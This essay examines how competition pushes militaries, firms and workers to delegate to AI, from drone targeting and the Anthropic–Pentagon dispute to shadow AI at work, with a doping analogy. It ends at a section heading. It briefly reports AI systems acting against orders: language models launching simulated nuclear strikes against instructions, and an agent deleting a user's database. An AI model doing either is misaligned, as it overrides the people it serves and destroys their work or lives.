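In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones to their targets by radio, using video from the drone's camera. Jamming often cuts the link near the target. Some drones now carry software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7.

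The pilot still picks the target but can no longer call off the attack if a soldier surrenders or a civilian car pulls up. Without the software, a jammed drone would usually miss, so the unit's extra hits come from the attacks that nobody can stop.

Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its wide use suggests that commanders want drones that hit their targets and that they have no particular wish to remove the pilot. The problem is harder when the pilot cannot see a target before the link is lost. A drone that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it is close to being able to search for one by itself.

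### What a person can check in twenty seconds

Software can also propose targets faster than people can examine them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, had matched the work of a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the Iraq war. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If the 20 people split those decisions evenly and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

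In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that about a tenth of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Nobody outside the military has been able to determine which account is right.

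In 20 seconds, a person can check details that are obvious from the file, such as the target's sex or whether the address matches the coordinates. Finding out whether the target belongs to an armed group requires reading the intercepted messages and asking where each came from. Suppose a list of 100 names includes ten people listed by mistake, two of them women. An officer who checks only the sex removes the two women and approves the other eight mistakes, so a human has formally approved every strike while exercising judgement about almost none of them.

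The time available to review each name depends largely on how many names there are. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. An army that wants real review must assign many more officers or strike far fewer targets, and either choice puts it behind an enemy that does neither. Requiring a person to approve each strike will not prevent rushed reviews unless the rule also protects the time and evidence that person needs. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the American assurance that humans make the final decisions, which is consistent with reviews of either length.

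### When automated forces react to each other

Scharre uses the term "flash war", named after the flash crash, for a conflict that automated forces begin or widen before people can stop it. For example, one side's drones move closer to a border, and the other side's air defences switch on their targeting radars. The drones then treat the radars as a threat, even though each system may be following its instructions correctly.

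Suppose each move is *r* times as strong as the one it answers. If *r* is 0.8, the exchange dies away. If *r* is 1.2, the thirtieth response is about 237 times as strong as the original move. With a move every six hours, thirty responses take more than a week, and the two governments have time to talk. With a move every ten seconds, they take five minutes. Both exchanges grow because *r* is above 1, but people can order a weaker response only in the slower one.

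No war has started this way, so the evidence comes from simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses an experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. A model that knows or suspects it is in a game may act differently with real weapons, and both sets of models are now old. The experiments are a reason to test such systems before trusting them with military decisions, but they do not show how likely a flash war is.

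Automation may also give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 15 to work out what their sensors have detected, and orders take five to send. That leaves a leader ten minutes to decide. Software that cut the analysis to five minutes would double the leader's time. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might also make fewer of the misjudgements that lead to war, but they warn that it could miss things people grasp intuitively and that an enemy could manipulate it.

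Rendall and colleagues treat the Soviet "dead hand", which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders, as a precedent for automating launch decisions. By most accounts, however, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

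Automating the observation and orientation stages of Boyd's cycle gives leaders more time to decide, whereas automating the decision stage removes that time. But the extra time is safe only if leaders use it to think. A commander who understands the situation ten minutes sooner can also strike ten minutes sooner, and an enemy who expects this has a reason to act faster too.

### Pledges, rules and an adversary's restraint

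States have made their strongest promises of human control for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These pledges cannot be verified, and states can still automate the warnings and analysis a leader would rely on. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

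Still, each state has a selfish interest in its adversary's restraint. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm, and Americans had as much to gain from that judgement as Soviet citizens did.

A nuclear state also has a strong reason to restrain itself. Suppose automating its launch decision added a 0.1% chance each year of an accidental strike. Over 30 years the risk would come to about 3%, and the state would suffer too, because its victim would probably retaliate. If it has submarines that can survive an attack and strike back later under human command, it gains little from automation. Keeping people in charge may then be its best choice whatever its rival does. A drone unit, by contrast, gets about five times as many hits by delegating the last seconds of an attack,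 and its mistakes mostly endanger people on the other side of the front. This helps explain why presidents will make promises about nuclear launch that they will not make about drones.

An adversary that keeps people in charge is safer to live beside, but it is also slower and therefore easier to defeat. When a state urges its rival to keep human control, the rival cannot tell whether the state wants a safer neighbor or a weaker opponent.

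Inspection might reassure the rival, but Fujimoto and Benz explain why AI is hard to inspect. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Experts have no comparable measurement for AI. A weapon that waits for approval and one that acts without it may differ only in their software, which the owner could change after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal limits may be premature, and discuss starting with openness about military AI research. Older arms agreements are weakening too. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

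Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution supporting further talks, and three voted against. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. But the convention's expert group had a mandate only to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference in November 2026. Even complete success would have given states only a text to negotiate from, not a binding rule. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power that expects to gain from autonomous weapons can block an agreement.

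American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level varies with the weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden attack from this review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in urgent cases. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites the directive's January 2023 version. That contract came out of a dispute over whether a supplier could set stricter limits than the Pentagon's own.

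### What refusal cost Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

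| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth tells military contractors to end all business with it; OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon |
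| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California suspends these measures |
| May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures were illegal retaliation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to rehear the case |

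Neither side was calling for weapons that operated without human involvement. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the department did not want them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but considered current AI too unreliable to power them. He said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

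Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had explained a danger directly to the Pentagon, which acknowledged the concern and kept its demand. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a serious argument for Hegseth's side, that commanders face operational uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights.

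Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Before Lin intervened, one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company forecast that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made this forecast for a lawsuit, and the injunction limited the damage within a month. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the company judged that the formal designation did not affect the vast majority of its customers. Anthropic still listed the risk in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that autumn, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

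Like any holdout, Anthropic risked losing business to rivals, but it also faced punishment by its customer, the Pentagon. Hegseth had designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that usually goes to firms with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but had gone much further to make an example of a critic. The appeals court majority disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

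Rivals quickly filled the commercial gap. OpenAI agreed terms on the day the deadline expired, and the War Department later announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". It also said it would avoid depending on any single vendor, a policy that would make a vendor's future refusal less disruptive.

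It is less clear whether rivals accepted the uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI announced the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 often leaves open whether human control is required. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics doubt whether such limits hold. OpenAI replies that it runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff, and that this would prevent their use inside a weapon. This may give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms technically.

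Claude also remained hard to replace despite its rivals, and a supplier in that position can more easily refuse a customer's demands. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still sending it draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

OpenAI said several other leading laboratories broadly shared its limits. It asked the Pentagon to offer all of them the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. If all the laboratories had insisted on Anthropic's wording, Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors. But no company could count on the others to insist, and the first to sign would win the work.

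### Weapons that commanders do not trust

Armed forces have their own reasons to go slowly. An unpredictable weapon can kill the troops who use it, and the officer who deployed it must answer for that. In the 1990s the US Navy retired a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for ships beyond the horizon. The Navy had never fired it in combat, and Scharre reports that officers were reluctant to launch it when they could not be sure what it would find. The US Army sent armed ground robots to Iraq in 2007 but never fired them at anyone. After the Patriot deaths, an American defence advisory board recommended giving operators more control.

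A military that delegates to an unreliable AI suffers the harm itself, so an accurate warning about unreliability can influence it, as it would a lender facing its own bad loans. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was partly such a warning, since it included the danger to American troops.

The same worry can count against a supplier that sets limits on how its AI is used. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, as saying that Claude might not work as the government wanted because "the model is still unpredictable". For the Pentagon, an AI system that declines an order is unreliable in much the same way as one that misunderstands it. Commanders who dislike unpredictable weapons may therefore ask for more obedient AI instead of more human judgement.

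Armed forces may give up some control over their weapons when the alternative is losing. Ukrainian units accept drones that nobody can recall because jamming would make a remotely controlled drone useless. Commanders also have less self-interest in preventing mistakes that kill only foreign civilians, although law, training and conscience restrain many of them.

Better testing will make individual weapons easier to trust, which will weaken this source of caution. It will do less to prevent flash wars, because an army can test its system against its own forces and what it knows of the enemy's, but the enemy will keep its real software secret until the fighting starts.

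## Employees who delegate without permission

An organisation can delegate to AI without anyone in charge deciding to, because employees may use AI at work without their employer's permission or knowledge. Security researchers call this shadow AI.

Suppose a lender has automated nothing, and its ten loan officers each read 20 applications a day. One officer finds that a public chatbot can summarise an application and suggest a decision, and now gets through 30. The lender bases bonuses on how far each officer is above or below the team's average. The chatbot adds 10 to the officer's output and 1 to the average, so it improves the officer's position relative to the average by 9, whatever the others do. If the officer considers the risk of getting caught and the loss of practice as bad as losing 4 applications a day, using the chatbot still leaves a gain of 5. The officers are in the same prisoner's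 dilemma as the ten lenders, because once all ten use the chatbot, nobody is ahead and each is 4 worse off than at the start.

The managers see only that output has risen by half. If they set next year's target at 30 files a day, an officer has 16 minutes for each file in an eight-hour day instead of 24, and anyone who still reads every file properly will miss the target. By then a chatbot is in effect deciding many of the lender's loans, although an officer signs each one and the lender's policy hasn't changed.

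Freelancers describe similar pressure. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed 200 more, along with 145 clients. Most of the freelancers used AI, and many felt they would fall behind without it. They also took tight deadlines as tacit permission. One said that an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday was "a clear green light for AI".

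There is also some evidence that faster work resets expectations. Xingqi Maggie Ye, who spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company, told Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school that what began as extra effort could become standard performance. That company gave its staff AI tools openly, but managers who don't know why output has risen may be even quicker to treat the increase as normal.

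### Why employees hide it

Employees can have reason to hide AI use even when it improves their work. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 online workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get a better-paid second job. When the evaluator could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, the workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling workers that the evaluator had been assured of their good record did not help.

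The workers' fear had some basis. When Almog had returning workers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. In an experiment, the software company Atlassian had 961 American office workers judge the same e-mail. Those who read that a colleague had used AI to write it were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that colleague for a prominent project.

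Direct managers may prefer not to know that their staff use AI without permission. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant with some responsibility for other staff admitted having "turned a blind eye" to AI use when the work seemed better. According to MarketingProfs, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 American workers by Cybernews, a security news site, found that 59% used unapproved AI tools and 57% said their manager knew and supported it. Senior staff were the most likely to use such tools. An employer's security team can understand the risk without influencing whether staff use these tools, because the people who set the deadlines benefit from the speed.

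### How common it is

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest survey with questions about concealing AI use. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used AI, 57% admitted using it in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own, and 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it. Both figures include people who did so only rarely; about 42% relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes.

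Surveys from 2026 mostly measure delegation without permission indirectly. Gallup asked American employees how often they used AI and whether their employer had adopted it. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports the results on frequency. Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, asked about AI use outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Atlassian asked workers how open they were about using AI.

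| Survey | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | February 2026; 23,717 US employees | Half use AI at work; 41% say their employer has adopted it |
| Lenovo | December 2025 to January 2026; 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third use AI outside IT control |
| Atlassian | April to May 2026; 1,006 US office workers | Nearly 80% say they are open about their use |

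The gap between the two Gallup figures suggests that some people use their own tools. It does not measure unsanctioned use, because employees may not know what their employer has adopted, and an employer may be happy for staff to use a public chatbot. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a representative survey of nearly 10,000 German employees in 2024. In that survey, 64% used AI at work, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool. The rest had adopted it informally, though their employers had not necessarily forbidden it.

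Higher figures often come from companies that profit from alarm. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaks. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 60% of them were willing to accept security risks from unsanctioned tools to work faster or meet deadlines, but this figure measures willingness rather than use. Older figures are also a poor guide. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, but many employers have adopted AI since.

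Even a disinterested pollster must rely on people to admit what they are hiding. *Underreporting of AI use*, a study of 338 university students, tried to estimate the resulting error by asking students about themselves and their peers. About 60% said they used AI, and almost 90% said their peers did. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, argued in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true figure was close to 90%. But students may overestimate their peers' use, as KQED notes. If the question is about a typical friend, nearly everyone could also truthfully answer yes even if only 60% of students use AI. At work, employees may instead overstate their use of AI if their employer promotes it.

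### From drafting to judgement

Most surveys don't distinguish between workers who have a chatbot tidy an e-mail and those who let it decide what to recommend. Only the second group has delegated a decision, although drafting help can also do serious damage.

Matthew Reeves, a lawyer at Butler Snow, used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions in an Alabama prisoner's lawsuit and did not check them. Some of the citations were invented. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it for legal research. The warning was accurate and Reeves's own career was at stake, but neither stopped him. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded Reeves and two colleagues and removed them from the case. She did not penalise the firm, which she found had taken reasonable precautions.

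In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a court report on a young child. The child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as a sign that the parents were providing suitable toys. The state's information regulator found in 2024 that the text downplayed the risk to the child, although this did not change the outcome of the case. The worker had not asked the chatbot to decide anything, but by delegating the writing also delegated part of the job of judging what the evidence meant.

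A rule that people must make the final decision would not have prevented this. Hwang and colleagues found that some clients, in their policies, told freelancers to avoid AI only at the "final decision stage", overlooking how earlier steps shape the result. They also found that freelancers often considered early brainstorming a minor task, while clients always treated coming up with ideas as major.

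### Agents that staff connect

An employee who pastes a file into a chatbot still has to act on the answer, whereas an AI agent can do that itself. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* that agents on an employee's computer can run commands, install software and call outside services with that employee's access rights. Many connect to files and databases through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI systems use other software. If a loan officer linked an agent to the customer database and e-mail, the agent could refuse applicants even though the lender had never authorized an AI system to do so.

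An employee may also ask an agent for a script that sorts applications, and the script may keep running after everyone has forgotten about it. Some scripts call AI models and create further tools. Canale and Soulis argue that unsanctioned software will grow exponentially if such tools multiply faster than the organisation removes them. For example, if every 100 tools led to eight new ones a month and the IT department removed five of every 100, the total would double in about two years. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument rather than a measurement.

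Model Context Protocol connections are already common among programmers. Canale and Soulis cite a software vendor's count of nearly 10,000 developers' computers, about half of which had at least one. Some of these connections were missing from the employer's central inventory. Programmers adopt such tools earlier than most staff, so the share among other employees is probably lower. Jason Lemkin knew that Replit's agent was running when it deleted his database. But an employer that doesn't know about an agent cannot limit what the agent has access to, and may not know where to look when data disappears.

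### Bans, approved tools and openness

Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A ban gives employees who keep using AI a reason to switch to devices their employer cannot monitor. Three of the software professionals in the study of blind and low-vision workers used AI on their own laptops instead of company machines. One said the choice was between using AI secretly and risking "lower productivity and being slower". Their disabilities made AI especially valuable to them, so other workers may be more willing to give it up.

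The Melbourne and KPMG study found that misuse such as uploading company data was most common where employers had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% under a policy that guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The study suggests that bans may be ineffective, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because employers may ban AI after staff have misused it, as Samsung did. The percentages also cover only people who use AI, and a ban may reduce their number. For example, if 60 of 100 employees use AI without a policy and a third of them upload company data, 20 people do so. If a ban cut the number of users to 20 and two thirds of them uploaded data, the total would fall to about 13, although those people would be harder to find.

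Staff who have an approved tool have less reason to use a forbidden one, but the approved tool does not reliably replace the forbidden one. In the same study, 70% of AI users relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Arntz and colleagues found that employees whose employer had introduced their main tool used AI more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains. But introducing a tool did not increase the number of users, and the survey did not track whether hidden use fell afterward.

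The evidence on making disclosure safe is more encouraging. In Atlassian's experiment, the stigma of laziness almost disappeared among participants whose teams celebrated AI use. But Atlassian did not assign people to those teams, and people who like AI may choose to work in them. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers were more likely to intend to disclose AI use when policies encouraged it, while clients more often wanted disclosure when they discouraged or prohibited AI, so the employers who most want disclosure may be the least likely to get it. Almog's result is also a warning, because workers followed the AI's advice less often when the evaluator could see it, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy.

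Changing targets would address the pressure itself, but none of these studies changed a team's targets and measured whether hidden use fell. Ye recommends pauses before major decisions and protected time for discussion, which are sensible given what she observed but remain untested. BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on such matters, reported that a clear strategy raised AI's impact by 25 percentage points, compared with five for better tools. That result concerns the benefits of AI and is weak evidence about concealment.

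### What an employer can do with the information

Accurate information is more likely to help inside a firm than between firms, because an employer can change its staff's incentives without anyone else's agreement. If the lender stopped paying officers for beating the team's average, the chatbot would lose its 9-file advantage. It would still make the work easier, which also matters. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 72% of AI users had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. The lender could also pay officers partly for how their loans turn out, but it would have to wait years for the results.

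Some unsanctioned use comes from misunderstanding, which information can correct. In the same study, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor of whether employees checked its output, and those who trusted AI more tended to check less. These are correlations, so training employees may not make them check more. Reeves, however, had been told both the rule and the reason for it.

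An employer has the most reason to act against unauthorised AI use when it harms the firm itself, for example by leaking source code. It has less reason to worry about the gradual loss of people who can judge a loan, and its officers' hidden use of AI may be winning it customers by making them faster. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. If a lender discovered that its officers had used a chatbot to reach 30 files a day, it could approve the chatbot or go back to 20, while its automated competitors continued to answer applicants in seconds.

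## Doping in sport: a race to the bottom under full knowledge

Athletes who dope, like loan officers who secretly use a chatbot, are trying to get ahead of competitors who can do the same. Doping means using banned drugs or methods to improve performance, and it can damage the athletes' own health. Sports bodies have spent decades trying to stop it, so there is a long record of the effects of warnings and penalties.

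The Norwegian philosopher Gunnar Breivik described doping as a prisoner's dilemma in 1987, and *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, 2004) developed the idea into a formal game. Two equally good athletes compete for a prize, and each secretly decides whether to take a drug. An athlete who takes it alone is sure to win. If both take it, or neither does, each has an even chance. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) restates the game, counting the downsides of doping, including side effects, only if the athlete is caught. But a drug also harms athletes who escape detection, so the example below counts the damage to health separately.

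Suppose the prize is worth 100, the drug does damage equivalent to 10 to an athlete's health, and the penalty for being caught is 100. Two clean athletes can each expect 50, but a clean athlete who faces a doped one gets nothing.

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of doping | Payoff from doping alone | Payoff to each if both dope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90 | 40 | Both dope |
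| 10% | 20 | 80 | 30 | Both dope |
| 30% | 40 | 60 | 10 | Both dope |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | −10 | Both stay clean |

With a 10% chance of being caught, doping adds 30 to an athlete's payoff whatever the rival does. Both athletes therefore dope, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both stayed clean. To deter doping, the expected penalty has to exceed 50, half the prize. Testers could raise the chance of catching a doper above 40%, or sports bodies could raise the penalty above 400. Raising the chance only to 30% would make both athletes worse off, because they would still dope and be punished more often. Haugen warns that anti-doping work can have this effect when it is too weak to change what athletes do.

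Testing deters doping less if it also catches innocent people. If a test flags half of dopers but also a fifth of clean athletes, doping raises the risk of a penalty by only 30 percentage points, and both athletes dope again. Larger prizes have the same effect. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) suggests that rising prizes and salaries may have driven the surge in doping cases in the late 1990s. It proposes punishing winners who fail a test more heavily than losers who fail one, so that sports bodies could deter doping with fewer tests.

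Berentsen also shows that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the athletes are equally good. Suppose a favourite would win 80% of clean races, the drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent, and taking it lowers an athlete's payoff by 45% of the value of winning. Each athlete's best choice then depends on what the other does. In equilibrium the favourite dopes 58% of the time and the underdog 42%, and the favourite wins only 73% of races. Both have lower expected payoffs than if the drug did not exist.

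Some athletes also care about fairness. In *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, Eber (2008) finds that this can turn the dilemma into an assurance game. If beating a clean rival by cheating felt as bad as losing 40, an athlete in the second row would stay clean against a clean rival and dope against a doped one. Such an athlete should stay clean only if the rival is more than 75% likely to be clean, so the choice depends on how common the athlete thinks doping is.

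### What cyclists knew

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, so the blood carries more oxygen. It can also thicken the blood and cause clots. Professional cyclists used it widely in the 1990s, when no test could detect it. In 1997 the International Cycling Union began barring men from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Riders could still use EPO as long as they stayed below the limit.

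In October 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency published its decision against Lance Armstrong, who had won the Tour de France seven times. It relied on sworn testimony from 26 people, including 15 riders. George Hincapie, a long-time teammate, said publicly that doping was so widespread that he had concluded he couldn't compete at the top without it. David Zabriskie had taken up cycling partly to escape a home damaged by his father's drug addiction. When his team offered him EPO in 2003, he asked how it would affect his health and then took it.

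Riders who confessed to doping said they had no choice. They had a motive to say so, and several received reduced bans for cooperating, but the treatment of riders who refused to dope supports their account. The French rider Christophe Bassons raced clean and wrote about doping in a newspaper column during the 1999 Tour. Other riders shunned him, Armstrong told him to leave, and he abandoned the race.

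In a study published in 2013, James Connor and colleagues asked 212 track and field athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed success but killed them within five years, and only two said yes. When the drug was illegal but had no other consequences, 25 said they would take it. When it was legal but still fatal, 13 did. These answers don't fit the popular explanation of doping, that elite athletes will accept almost any harm to win, although the American physician Robert Goldman, who asked athletes the same question from 1982, reported that about half said yes.

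These answers were to a hypothetical question, but they suggest that athletes respond to information about harm to themselves when the harm is large enough. In the example above, a truthful study showing that the drug's harm was 60 instead of 10 would stop both athletes from doping, even without drug testing. EPO users knew the drug was risky, but could reasonably think the risk was less bad than the certain loss of a career.

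### How many athletes dope

Few athletes will admit to doping if the answer can be traced to them. In 2011, researchers working for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for most international sport, tried a survey method that hides each person's answer. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from the athletics world championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

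Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete said whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and could not tell which question it answered.

They could still estimate how many athletes had doped. Of every 100 athletes, about 33 would get the birthday question, and about half of those would say yes. If 46 of the 100 said yes, roughly 29 of those answers came from the 67 athletes who got the doping question, which is about 44% of them. Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the world championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. After removing the fastest answers, which might have been careless, they put the figures at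 no less than 30% and 45%. Drug tests were positive for 2 of 440 athletes at the first event and 24 of 670 at the second.

Andrea Petróczi, a co-author of that study, later published much lower figures from a second survey method used at the same events. Athletes counted how many of five statements were true, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only the total. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 21.2% of athletes at the world championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. It also estimated that almost a third of the athletes at the world championships had not followed the instructions.

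Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the second method also put the use of vitamins and other supplements at 8.6%, whereas other research finds that about 70% of elite athletes take them. They suggested that athletes had lost count of the true statements and showed that, if so, the same answers fit a doping rate of 37–40%. This is a strong reason to distrust the lower figures, but it does not prove the higher ones.

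Estimates from other groups are mostly lower. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and estimated that 22.6% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had ever doped. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,398 American athletes, of whom 6.5–9.2% admitted using a banned substance or method in the past year. The most common was cannabis, which is banned only in competition. Many of the athletes in the pooled studies competed at a lower level than world championships. Most of the Americans had competed at the Olympics, Paralympics or world championships, but they had more reason to lie because the survey asked them directly.

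Even the lower figures imply that tests miss most dopers. If 21.2% of the 440 athletes tested at the world championships had doped in the past year, the tests caught about 2% of them. If 43.6% had, the tests caught 1%. Athletes also face tests during the rest of the year, so their overall risk of being caught was higher, but it was probably far below the 40% needed in the example.

The dispute also matters to athletes who would stay clean if their rivals did. If they believed 21.2% of their rivals doped, they would think each one 79% likely to be clean, just above the 75% they need to stay clean themselves. If they believed the figure was 43.6%, they would dope. An accurate estimate could therefore prevent doping or spread it, depending on the number. According to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* (2025), promoters of the Enhanced Games, a competition that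 permits drugs, have cited a high doping rate in their publicity.

### Raising the chance of being caught

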